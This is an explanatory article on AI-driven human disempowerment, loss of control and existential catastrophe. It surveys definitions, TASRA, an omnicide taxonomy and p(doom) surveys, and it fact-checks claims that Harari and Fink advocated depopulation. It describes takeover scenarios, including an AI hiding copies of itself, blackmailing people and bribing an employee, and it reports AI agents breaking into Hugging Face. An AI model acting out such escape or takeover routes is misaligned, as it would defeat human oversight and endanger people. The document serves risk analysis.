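# Loss of Human Control to AI, Deliberate Culling, and the Idea of a Post-Human Civilization

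## What disempowerment, loss of control and existential catastrophe mean

Human disempowerment by artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothetical outcome in which people lose the ability to command resources and influence events, whether or not anyone dies. Ordinary people have some power over firms and states because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems came to do most of the work and make most of the decisions, that power might weaken or disappear. Philosophers and AI researchers discuss disempowerment as one form of existential catastrophe, the permanent loss of most of the value humanity's future could have had.

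People often confuse disempowerment with deliberate culling or a post-human civilization. Deliberate culling is the intentional killing of a large part of humanity by people who hold power. A post-human civilization is one that AIs or posthumans (beings with at least one basic capacity far beyond what any present human can reach) would mainly run. Disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it or being killed, and the term does not imply that humanity ought to make way for anything.

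### Why survival is not enough

The usual definition of existential risk goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A car theft is personal and "endurable" because the owner can get over it, while a fatal car crash is personal and "terminal". The terminal category also includes harms that people survive but that cripple them irreversibly and leave them with far less chance of the life they aspire to. Bostrom's examples include a lifetime prison sentence and permanent enslavement.

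An existential risk is one that is terminal for humanity as a whole, which in Bostrom's words means it would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The loss of potential must be permanent. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years as horrible but endurable for the world, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept the core of this definition and split existential risk into four classes: human extinction, permanent stagnation, "flawed realization" and the later ruin of a civilization that had started well. Flawed realization means that humanity reaches something close to the best technology physically possible, but in a way that is dismal and beyond repair. Disempowerment by AI fits this class best, since an AI-run economy could have superb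 technology and use it for ends that nobody values. The fit is imperfect because Bostrom's scale of severity refers to death or a lasting, drastic fall in quality of life, and people who live comfortably but have no say in their future have suffered neither. Their situation counts as an existential catastrophe only because the definition also covers lost potential.

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would do that, and so would a permanent collapse of civilization. Ord adds the "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization survives but is stuck in a form with little or no value. An EA Forum entry explains that he divides dystopias by whether most, some or none of the people living in them want them. The kind that nobody wants is the important one for AI, because it allows for a terrible outcome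 that no one intended.

Ord makes the same point in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from his book published by Nautilus, where he writes that humanity controls its own fate and chimpanzees do not. Chimpanzees in a well-run reserve may have plenty to eat, but people decide whether the reserve stays open.

The case for calling a permanent loss of influence a catastrophe, even if humanity remains alive and prosperous, is that much of the value of the long future lies in what people could still do with it, such as ending disease or correcting injustices they do not yet recognise. People without influence cannot decide to do any of that. Whoever or whatever directs the world's resources will determine how the future goes, and if its aims have little to do with anything worthwhile, most of the value is lost even though everyone is alive.

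The last step is the easiest to dispute, since a benevolent ruler might use the resources well. *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute, allows for this in its definition, which counts disempowerment as a catastrophe if it makes the future substantially worse than continued human control would have. Others think that losing the power to choose is already a great loss, even under a kind ruler. Forecasts about AI can't settle this ethical disagreement.

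What counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on who "humanity" includes and how the loss is measured. Bostrom uses the word to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Ord, in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, includes any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. On these readings, the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be an existential catastrophe if worthy successors carried on. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define the catastrophe as a loss of potential or of expected value, meaning the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. If humans handed all control to AI systems with a one-in-ten chance of ruling well, a wonderful future would still be possible, so the potential would arguably survive, but the expected value would drop steeply.

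### Rich without a say, then unable to buy food

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of disempowerment. It describes people as disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". It also distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. An example of a single household, with invented figures, shows the difference.

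Relative disempowerment means that people keep or increase their wealth while their share of influence shrinks. For example, a family might live on £100,000 a year until AI systems take over both parents' jobs. Income from shares and a dividend that the government pays everyone then raise the family's income to £150,000. Over the same period the economy grows tenfold, so the family's share of total income falls to 15% of what it was. The parents cannot strike, because no employer needs them. They can boycott a company, but if it sells mainly to other AI-run companies, the boycott will hardly affect it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that growth and visible prosperity could hide this change while it happens.

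Now suppose that AI-run firms start to bid for the land and energy that the family depends on for food and heating. The cost of food, rent and heating rises fivefold, to £200,000. The family's income has not fallen, but it no longer covers necessities. This is absolute disempowerment, in which people lose so much influence that they cannot secure basic needs or freedoms. Kulveit and colleagues describe another way this could happen. As human customers become a tiny part of the market, firms may stop maintaining the supply chains that serve them. The family could then lack food even though other goods, such as entertainment in virtual worlds full of AI characters, might stay very cheap.

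The example also shows that losing jobs does not necessarily lead to absolute disempowerment. If the family had owned farmland, the same rise in prices would have made it richer. A single household in the first position is not new either, since many retired people live on investments and have no employer to bargain with. But other people's work and spending still shape the economy those retirees live in, and the terms become alarming when they describe nearly everyone at once.

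Relative disempowerment is also hard to judge by how well people are doing. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools for art and communication than ever before but remain marginal within modern states. They admit a similar future for human culture as a whole would not be obviously bad in itself. They worry that people in that position could do much less to change course if things got worse.

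Either form of disempowerment can be temporary or permanent. A famine can leave people absolutely disempowered for two years before they recover. People who lose influence but remain comfortable might never regain it, so under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions their loss, rather than the famine, could be the existential catastrophe.

### Loss of control, and how takeover differs from drift

"Loss of control" refers to the position of AI systems, and "disempowerment" to that of people. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, has the nearest thing to an official definition of loss of control. It describes scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, this would require AI systems that are able to undermine human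 control and inclined to do so, and people would have to deploy them where they had the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some find human extinction by this route plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

The phrase "extremely costly or impossible" covers two very different situations, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole framework on separating them. If regaining control is "extremely costly", humanity faces severe losses but may still recover. If it is impossible, the loss of control lasts indefinitely, though it need not involve extinction and could instead leave humanity completely marginalised. Only the impossible case is permanent in the sense that Bostrom and Ord require.

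A footnote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that their own control erodes. The report's chapter on loss of control covers the active kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from August 2026, includes both kinds in its definition and refers to "no clear path to regaining control". According to the Consensus, the evidence so far concerns particular capabilities and does not show that current systems could cause full loss of control.

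*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that existing work often leaves "control" undefined. It also argues that enough disruption could make humans lose control without any AI gaining it. Similarly, a driver who skids on ice loses control of the car even though nobody else is steering.

Loss of control and disempowerment can therefore each happen without the other. If a rogue program copied itself onto thousands of servers and survived every attempt to remove it, it would be outside anyone's control, and regaining control might be extremely difficult, yet most people would have as much influence over their lives as before. A dictator whose AI police obeyed every order would have firm control of the AI, but the population would be thoroughly disempowered.

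In an AI takeover, both happen together, because AI systems actively seize power from humans. Ord sketches one possible course in the Nautilus extract. A highly intelligent system gets onto the internet and hides thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers. It then takes over millions of machines, steals money through them, and pays, blackmails or persuades people to act for it. Next it escalates, perhaps by improving its own intelligence, developing new weapons or manipulating world leaders. Ord presents this as an illustration, and as a lower bound on what might be possible. The scenario assumes a system that has its own aims, which conflict with human aims, and is capable enough to win.

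Gradual disempowerment needs neither. Firms, governments and individuals each replace people with AI because it is cheaper or better, and together their decisions reduce human influence. No system has to conspire, and power may not change hands on any particular day. The full argument has six claims and rests on how far institutions depend on human work. Much work on AI safety concerns alignment, the degree to which a system does what people want. A perfectly obedient system would not seize power from its owner, but if every company told such a system to cut costs, the household in the example could still end up without a say. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be sufficient to prevent gradual disempowerment.

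But the two can make each other more likely. A society that had handed its banks, power grids and armies to AI would be much easier for a hostile system to take over, and a failed takeover might leave damaged institutions more dependent on whatever AI still worked.

### When a loss of influence counts as permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki's October 2026 preprint, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, gives the most explicit test for distinguishing a temporary setback from a permanent loss. It identifies three existential endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent human disempowerment. Surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilization's long-term direction and have permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it. Heavy dependence on AI, temporary delegation, and a finite interruption of control do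 not meet this test.

To have meaningful influence over AI, people need a practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape its important objectives, challenge its decisions and revise the arrangements under which it operates. They don't need to supervise every action of every machine. A parliament that delegates the running of the railways to an AI system keeps its influence if it can take the job back. If nobody remembers how to run a railway and no replacement exists, the parliament may be unable to take the job back even if it still has the legal right to.

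Sienicki and Sienicki write human agency at time $t$ as a number between 0 and 1:

$$H_{\text{agency}}(t) \in [0,1]$$

Zero means no meaningful agency and one means strong, effective human influence. The paper adds that this is "not a calibrated scale". Nobody has established what would make a society a 0.4, and the number doesn't show how influence is shared among people or which decisions they can still contest. A society in which ten people decide everything might get the same score as one in which everyone has a small say.

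Even a perfectly measured score would describe only one moment. Two imaginary societies in 2060 could both score 0.1. In one, AI systems make almost every important decision, but courts can still overrule them, and the public could vote to replace them with trained people. In the other, people no longer have any of these ways to take back control. Only the second society is permanently disempowered, so a low score cannot prove that disempowerment is permanent.

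For the chance of escape, Sienicki and Sienicki use a separate quantity:

$$Q_{\text{agency}} = P(E_{\text{agency}}^{c} \mid F)$$

Here $F$ is some hazardous process involving AI, $E_{\text{agency}}$ is the permanent loss of meaningful agency, and the superscript $c$ means that the loss does not occur. If $Q_{\text{agency}}$ is 0.05, the estimated chance of permanent loss is 95%. This is a forecast, and the loss might still not occur. To show that it has occurred, one would have to explain why people have no realistic way to regain meaningful agency.

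The same framework shows how an estimate of existential risk can leave out disempowerment altogether. Let $C$ be a civilization-scale catastrophe caused through AI, and let $E$ be the event that humanity reaches at least one of the three endpoints. The total risk is then

$$P(E) = P(E \cap C) + P(E \cap C^{c})$$

To use invented numbers, if the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and the chance of avoiding every endpoint after one is 80%, the first term is 10% × 20%, or 2%. The second term includes gradual disempowerment without any such catastrophe. If that term were 3%, the total would be 5%, and an analyst who considered only catastrophes would have missed more than half of it.

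The test is demanding, probably rightly, given how often supposedly permanent regimes have fallen. Its weak point is that people will disagree about which routes back are "realistic". The two halves of the test are also linked, because people restore lost influence with money, votes, strikes, skills and sometimes force, which are themselves forms of influence. A society at 0.5 may still have plenty of these, but one close to zero may have none. Recovery would then have to start with something other than human effort, such as AI systems breaking down without human maintenance or handing power back.

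## How writers separate drift, accident and intent to kill

Four questions distinguish most scenarios about AI and humanity's future: whether anyone intends harm, who intends it, whether people die, and whether the result can be undone. The answers can combine in almost any way. A dictator with obedient AI police intends harm but might kill nobody, while a family that can no longer outbid AI-run firms might starve even though nobody meant it harm. People get confused when they infer one answer from another, for example by concluding that somebody must want people dead because people could die.

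### Kaczynski's split and Joy's essay

An early version of these distinctions appears in the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. The Washington Post (1995) printed it under duress, jointly with The New York Times. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, came across a long passage from it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and quoted it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000).

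Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people, so no human work is needed. The machines then either make their own decisions or stay under human control.

Kaczynski expects that if machines make their own decisions, people will leave more and more decisions to them because the results are better. Eventually the decisions that keep society running will become too complex for people to make, and nobody will be able to switch the machines off because "turning them off would amount to suicide". He expects neither a voluntary handover nor a revolt by the machines, and he declines to guess how they would behave once people can't switch them off.

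If people keep control, he expects it to belong to a tiny elite that no longer needs anyone else's work. What happens to everyone else then depends on the elite's character. A ruthless elite might exterminate them. A humane one might use propaganda, or psychological or biological techniques, to lower the birth rate until they died out. A soft-hearted elite might keep everyone fed, healthy and busy with hobbies, but with no more freedom than domestic animals.

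The passage presents extermination as one of three possibilities that all start from the same loss of bargaining power, and does not predict a cull. An elite that needs nobody's work has lost one reason to keep people alive, but it still needs a reason to kill them. A claim that any real elite plans to do this would need evidence.

Joy's wording differs from the Post's only in small ways, such as people letting machines make "more of their decisions" instead of "more and more of their decisions". Where he stops quoting matters more, because Kaczynski goes on to consider a future in which AI fails and human work remains necessary, and another in which people keep busy by shining each other's shoes. Kaczynski also concedes that his scenarios "do not exhaust all the possibilities". But he claimed he could imagine no plausible future more palatable than these, and he had a motive to say so, because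 he wanted to recruit people for a revolution against industrial society.

Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning. He read the passage as an account of unintended consequences, like the resistant bacteria that come from overusing antibiotics. That reading fits the drift into dependence but not the ruthless elite, who would kill intentionally.

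Joy's essay also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined robot industries competing for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Moravec added that governments could tax those industries and support people comfortably, perhaps for a long time. Joy himself feared that self-replicating technologies would enable individuals and small groups to cause mass destruction. The essay covers drift, elites, markets and killing by individuals or small groups, but does not classify them.

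### TASRA and the question of who is accountable

In *TASRA* (2023), Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, AI researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, classify risks using a method that safety engineers use to trace every way a system could fail. They start from harm to a whole society and ask a series of questions about the people who created the AI technology, and the first "no" determines the type of risk.

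| Question about the creators | Type of risk if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is there a unified group that is mainly accountable for the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
| Do they expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Willful indifference |
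| Are they criminals or others who do not act for a state? | 6. State weaponization |

Creators who intend harm and do not act for a state fall under type 5, criminal weaponization.

The scheme is most useful for what people loosely call accidents. If a company generates artificial hate speech to train a filter and the collection leaks onto the internet, the effect is bigger than the company expected. An email assistant with a billion users might learn that people accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous, and gradually leave them distrustful of each other, which is a worse effect than expected. But if employees warn the managers and the managers carry on because the product is profitable, the harm is no longer an accident, even though the managers don't plan to hurt anyone.

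Type 1 covers harm for which no single group is accountable. Critch and Russell give the 2010 "flash crash" as a real example. Trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes, before people intervened and reversed the damage.

Their fictional example, the "Production Web", is harder to reverse. Companies automate management and then almost every other job, because firms that keep human workers cannot match the prices of those that don't. Living standards rise at first. Automated companies in mining, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing then begin to supply each other, until as a group they no longer need people as workers or customers. Auditors cannot follow what the companies do. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, people depend on them for basic needs.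 At best, humanity shuts the companies down and endures decades of economic dislocation and perhaps famine. At worst, it goes to war with them or dies out before it can organise a defence.

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from the literature, records who or what causes each risk and whether the harm is intended. Writers consistently attribute malicious use to humans acting on purpose. Many disagree about how to describe risks from several AI systems interacting, and no combination of cause and intent accounts for more than 32% of the entries on those risks.

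Critch and Russell's questions also concern only the creators' intentions, so there is no separate type for an AI system that developed its own aim of killing people. The questions don't distinguish a harm that ruins lives from one that kills nearly everyone, either.

### Five routes to omnicide

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, addresses both gaps. It covers only omnicide, in which all or almost all humans are killed. Critch and Tsimerman classify an omnicide as unintentional if no intent to kill lay behind it, and otherwise by whether the intent belonged to a state, another institution, individuals or an AI system. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the first one it matches.

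Each category comes with a story. In the story about states, robots and cheap solar power make countries self-sufficient, so they have less to lose from fighting their trading partners. Leaders program millions of drones to attack automatically if an enemy crosses certain red lines. One violation triggers a response that crosses another red line, and the machines keep fighting as the people die.

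The institutions in the second story are robotics companies that have become powerful enough to fight governments. One secretly develops a lethal pathogen and a vaccine for its own staff, then releases the pathogen and tries to bargain with the vaccine. The bargaining fails, and most humans die within months.

Individuals could also deliberately kill humanity without an army or a large company. Critch and Tsimerman imagine small groups who want humanity dead and use AI assistants to rehearse an attack in a simulated world until they have removed the plan's weak points.

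In the story about AI, a system that runs a social network has learned a drive to survive by imitating people. It bribes and frightens an employee of another company into giving it a more capable system. The two systems win a war with the help of human allies. The survivors are then disempowered, but the systems keep them comfortable and entertained, and many are content. Later, when the systems no longer need human workers, they harvest people as building material and fuel.

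Critch and Tsimerman attach no probabilities to these illustrations, which they use to argue that the categories call for different precautions. Better control of pathogens might stop the robotics company but would do nothing about automated red lines.

### From office correspondence to solar panels

The unintended omnicide starts with AI systems doing ordinary office work. By 2026, they handle business correspondence in many industries, and customers who reach a human ask for a machine instead. From 2027, humanoid robots do laundry, accounts and deliveries. They soon make up perhaps 2% of the human-shaped figures on big-city streets. They listen patiently and keep secrets, and many people come to regard them as friends.

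By 2028 or 2029, people are debating whether robots are conscious and whether owning them is slavery. More and more jurisdictions grant some robots legal rights like those of humans. Politicians promise to follow the advice of AI systems, which manage the economy better than they do. Some countries eventually let AI systems stand for office.

In 2030, unionised robots enter the workforce as legal persons. They pledge their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon outperform humans at almost every remaining job and become the world's main producers and consumers. Humans become a minority of the electorate. A few people still own intelligent machines where the law allows it, but most people no longer matter to the economy.

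Farming then becomes less profitable than covering the land with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines. Food supplies shrink, and pollution in some regions reaches levels toxic to people but not to robots. People protest, but they have neither economic power nor enough votes. Some turn to violence, and the machines kill them "as pests". Farming stops worldwide, and within a few years most of the remaining humans starve or die from other side effects of the machine economy.

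In this story, people have to lose political power before they lose their food. They lose it because robots gain legal rights, including the vote, and come to outnumber human voters. If the robots never got the vote, a human majority could protect farmland even at a loss, or tax the robot industries as Moravec suggested. The scenario therefore requires machines to outbid humans in the market and governments to fail or stop answering to humans.

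The machines' deliberate killing of the protesters also fits poorly with Critch and Tsimerman's claim that no one in the scenario has a goal of killing humans. The omnicide can still count as unintended because most of the deaths come from hunger and other side effects, not from the attack on the protesters.

### Critch's estimate from 2024

A year before the taxonomy, Critch (2024) estimated the chance of extinction by a similar route in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He gave humanity about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI. He saw about a 35% chance that people would lose control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, which could do most of the work people do, and go extinct as a result. He gave another 50% to people gradually ceding control of the Earth to AGI and then dying from pollution, resource depletion,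 armed conflict or a combination of these.

Critch placed most of the risk in the near future. He thought there was a 28% chance that an early loss of control would seal humanity's fate by 2030, with everyone dead before 2040. He put a 40% chance on the gradual route doing so between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

The 35% and 50% can be added only if no future counts towards both. In comments on the LessWrong copy, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch explained that he separates the two by cause. If people lose control of an AI system and it then builds an economy that starves them, he counts that outcome towards the 35%. The 50% covers only futures where no such loss of control comes first.

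The 50% includes extinction that some people knowingly tolerate. Critch expected between 1% and 10% of people to do so, and to gain power from the process until AI replaced them too. He called this acceptance "successionism". Their attitudes range from indifference and short-term greed to a belief that humanity deserves to disappear. The later taxonomy might separate these people. The actions of a businessman who merely tolerates extinction might lead to unintended omnicide, while a misanthrope who works towards it might belong among individuals who intend to kill.

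The figures are Critch's personal forecast. He based his view of AI developers on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, not a representative survey, and gave no calculation for the 50%. One reader replied that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most economic and political power, and that the harder problem is getting them to agree that extinction is coming and on what would prevent it. The 2025 taxonomy neither repeats nor revises Critch's probabilities.

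### Cases that strain the categories

The word "intentional" can be misleading. Suppose two governments each mean to kill 50,000 enemy soldiers, but their automated weapons escalate until nearly everyone on Earth is dead. Critch and Tsimerman call this intentional omnicide, even though neither government wanted it, by analogy with the legal doctrine of transferred intent. In its familiar form, the doctrine means that someone who shoots at one person and kills another cannot plead that the death was an accident.

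The rule is reasonable for assigning blame, because the governments chose to kill, but it is a poor guide to motive. "Intentional omnicide by states" can describe a war in which no leader wanted humanity to die, so the label is not evidence of a plan to cull humanity. Identifying such a plan requires knowing how many people the leaders meant to kill.

The opposite problem arises when people foresee deaths without intending them. For example, the directors of an energy company might know that their solar farms will cause a famine and build them anyway. Critch and Russell classify this as willful indifference. In the later tree, if the directors had no intent to kill, the famine would count as unintentional, as would a disaster that nobody foresaw. Yet a warning might stop people who don't know about the danger, while the directors already know and would need some other reason to stop.

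Critch and Tsimerman leave falling births out of the tree because killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent, and they apologise in case the omission is a conceptual or moral failing. But Kaczynski's "humane" elite would cause extinction on purpose without necessarily killing anyone. Extinction could also result from private choices, if most people preferred AI companions to raising families.

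The two versions differ in intent, but both would leave people a long time to change course. If each generation were half the size of the one before, 8 billion people would still have about 8 million descendants after ten generations, or roughly 300 years. People could reverse the decline as long as they could still have children and were free to do so. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise distinguish losing the ability to reproduce from completed extinction, since humans would still be alive and technology might help.

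Even omnicide can leave survivors. If one person in 10,000 lived, about 800,000 people would remain. They might rebuild, or be too scattered and poorly equipped to survive. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a case for extinction must explain why people in different places and circumstances would all fail to adapt. In several of the omnicide stories, "most" or "almost all" humans die, so the stories do not show that nobody could recover.

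AI systems can also do damage on purpose without intending to hurt people. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found no aim to harm people. A break-in by AI is therefore not enough to show an intent to kill.

### What public statements and surveys count together

Public debate often replaces these distinctions with one number, p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that some people use "doom" only for literal extinction, while others include further outcomes. The number became widely known in September 2026, when Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew huge attention. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic over odds of 10%,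 20% or far more.

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) put two different claims under one headline. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that 10% seemed a reasonable estimate of the risk of human extinction. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and said that most people could die, which is alarming but short of extinction.

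Formal statements also differ in whether they separate disempowerment from extinction. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement names extinction as the risk from AI and does not mention disempowerment. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses humans until certain conditions are met. It lists "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" separately from extinction, so someone could sign it because they worry about losing influence, even if they think extinction is very unlikely.

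AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, has asked about "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as a single outcome. In its 2023 survey, the median estimate of its likelihood was 5% when the question covered future AI advances in general. A different group of researchers was asked only about cases where humans are unable to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Those cases are a subset of the first question's, so they cannot be more likely. The answers therefore depend partly on wording and are not precise measurements.

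The latest available result, from February 2026, also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. Among 59 people at an event who agreed to publish their answers, the median probability of either outcome before 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%. The group was too small and self-selected to represent AI researchers in general, and the combined figure doesn't show which outcome they thought more likely. Someone who answered 25% could have given extinction 24% and disempowerment without extinction 1%, or the reverse. A person with the first view would have most reason to work on preventing mass death, while a person with the second might care more about who controls the economy and the state.

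## Whether powerful people plan to cull humanity, or would come to

Some people believe that billionaires, governments or the World Economic Forum (WEF) already plan to kill off most of humanity. The WEF is a Swiss-based organisation best known for its annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos. A separate argument, which does not depend on any such plan, is that people who controlled automated industry and automated weapons would have less reason to keep everyone else alive, and that some might therefore come to kill on a huge scale.

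The best-known evidence for a plot consists of public remarks by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari and by Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment company BlackRock.

### What Harari said about "useless people"

The phrase "useless people" comes from a March 2015 conversation between Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, which the nonprofit Edge published. Malashenko (2023) quotes the conversation at length in *Video Does NOT Show 'Lead Advisor To The World Economic Forum'*, written for the fact-checking site Lead Stories. Kahneman said that as people became unnecessary, mass unemployment and unrest would follow, and asked whether Harari had thought about the social side. Harari answered that he had no solution, and that the biggest question of the coming decades might be "what to do with all these useless people".

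His best guess was that food would not be a problem, because technology could feed everybody. He expected boredom and a loss of meaning to be harder problems, and supposed that most people would turn to drugs and computer games. He called this "just a wild guess". He compared the situation to 1800, when the Industrial Revolution was creating a new urban working class and nobody knew what to do about it.

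In November 2023, a man in an Instagram video told viewers that the WEF's "lead adviser" was revealing what the elites were planning, and then played part of this answer by Harari. The clip starts with the words about boredom and omits the sentence just before them, in which Harari says that technology could feed everybody.

The other famous remark comes from an interview with Chris Anderson, then the head of TED, which the TED Audio Collective posted on 9 August 2022. Harari argued that in the mid-20th century, Roosevelt, Hitler and Stalin all needed millions of workers and soldiers to build the future they wanted. Now, he said, "we just don't need the vast majority of the population", because the future depends on technologies such as AI and bioengineering, to which most people contribute nothing except perhaps their data. The conversation may be older, since The TED Interview released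 an episode called *Yuval Noah Harari reveals the real dangers ahead* in 2019.

The Journal, an Irish news site, checked the quotation against the full interview. A few minutes after the quoted remarks, Harari suggests that societies could treat raising children and building communities as important jobs and pay people to do them. In that case, he says, "maybe these dystopian scenarios will not come true at all". The Journal judged it misleading to suggest that he welcomed a smaller population or the replacement of people by AI.

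Harari's sentence is easy to misuse because of the word "we". After the passage about Roosevelt, Hitler and Stalin, "we" refers to whoever is building the future, but when the sentence is quoted alone, he sounds like a member of a ruling group describing what his group wants. Harari also overstated his case, since firms and states in 2022 still depended on billions of workers, customers and taxpayers. His sentence works better as a forecast of disempowerment than as a description of the present.

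### How the remarks became a plot

Six days after the interview appeared, the American writer Leo Hohmann published an article about it. The Finnish translation, *Yuval Noah Harari paljastaa* (Hohmann, 2022), claims that Harari had confirmed in one sentence what "conspiracy theorists" had said for years, that a globalist elite wants to rid the world of people it considers useless. In *World Economic Forum admits that depopulation is their goal*, the Substack writer intelligiblenoise went further and attributed the remark to the Forum itself.

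That post also quotes a passage that suggests the opposite. In it, Harari speaks as someone who feels that the people building the new technologies no longer need him and hopes they might "throw some crumbs my way like universal basic income". He adds that feeling useless is psychologically much worse than feeling exploited. Harari is describing how it feels to be left behind, but intelligiblenoise read the passage as thinly veiled disdain.

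In October 2022, the website NewsPunch claimed that a leaked video showed Klaus Schwab, the WEF's founder, planning a "mass extinction event". Malashenko (2022), in *'Evil WEF Leader' Was NOT Caught Planning 'Mass Extinction Event'*, traced the video to two interviews that were already public, neither with Schwab. One was Harari's TED interview. In the other, at a WEF summit in 2019, the Indian guru Sadhguru said of religious groups, "They want more souls. I want less on the planet." Sadhguru did want a smaller population, but he was talking about pressure on water and forests and said nothing about killing anyone.

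Fact-checkers also looked into whether Harari held a position at the WEF. Malashenko found that he was not on the Forum's board of trustees. AAP FactCheck's *Bonkers Bible claim twists author's words* cites a WEF spokesman who told USA Today that Harari was neither an adviser nor an employee. He speaks at its events, however, and the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) lists him as a guest at that year's Davos meeting. The spokesman's denial is weak evidence on its own, since an organisation accused of a secret plot would deny it whether or not it was true. But the claim would fail even if Harari were Schwab's closest adviser, because what he said does not describe a plan.

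In a talk quoted in Lead Stories' *'Top WEF Official' Did NOT Say That 'Dangerous Conspiracy Theorists Must Be Eliminated'* (2023), Harari says such theories appeal to people because a global cabal is a simple explanation for wars, epidemics and poverty. It also absolves everyone else of blame and implies that getting rid of a few people would solve everything. The fact-check's title suggests that the talk had been misrepresented as a call to eliminate conspiracy theorists.

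### Fink on shrinking populations

Fink made these remarks on a panel called "Investing Amid Global Fracture" at a special WEF meeting in April 2024. The Sociable (2024) reported that he expected a divide between developing countries with an educated middle class and those with booming populations but little education. Among developed countries, he said, the "big winners" would be those with shrinking populations, because they would rapidly develop robotics and AI, and because the social problems of "substituting humans for machines" (he evidently meant machines for humans) would be far easier to handle there. In a fuller extract in HackerNoon's *BlackRock's Larry Fink on Social Challenges in Human-Machine Substitution*, he contrasts this view with what people "always used to think" about shrinking populations.

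In an invented example, two countries each have 50 million workers and 50 million jobs, and machines take 10 million jobs in each over 20 years. In the country with few births, retirement cuts the workforce to 40 million, so everyone who wants a job can still have one. In the other country, the workforce grows to 60 million, and 20 million people are left without work unless new jobs appear. The first country has an easier time because fewer people were born there decades earlier, so Fink's forecast could come true without anyone dying early.

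Fink's remarks changed a good deal as others repeated them. The Substack writer healthranger, in *Don’t Invest in Your Own Extermination*, claims that Fink "openly promoted depopulation" and advocated replacing people with machines "in developing nations", but Fink was talking about developed countries. Healthranger tells readers that buying AI shares means paying for their own destruction, and recommends gold, silver and land instead.

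Fink's tone can fairly be called cold, since he was discussing which countries would win while others faced mass unemployment. But he has also warned about that danger. *BlackRock's billionaire CEO warns AI could be capitalism's next big failure* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026 he tied AI to the inequality that has grown since the Cold War. This can't prove what he privately wants, but it would be an odd thing to stress if he regarded the people who lose out as disposable.

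### Why a forecast is not a wish

In both cases, someone says that many people will lose their economic value, and others conclude that he wants those people gone. The prediction alone doesn't support that conclusion, because many people who make it have no such wish. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, expect AI to make human work less necessary, and they wrote their paper to help prevent the consequences.

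Some people hold extreme views about humanity's future. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the AI industry, accuses some AI enthusiasts of "pro-extinctionism", but believing that humanity should give way to machines is different from planning to kill people.

Evidence of a plan to cull humanity would be something like the minutes of the Wannsee conference of January 1942, where Nazi officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews. The minutes list the number of Jews in each country and discuss deportation. Comparable evidence today would be orders, budgets, stockpiled weapons or testimony from people who had been asked to take part. The Harari and Fink clips contain none of this. That doesn't rule out a secret plot, but a sinister reading of public interviews is not enough to support such a grave claim.

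### The "Populectomy" argument

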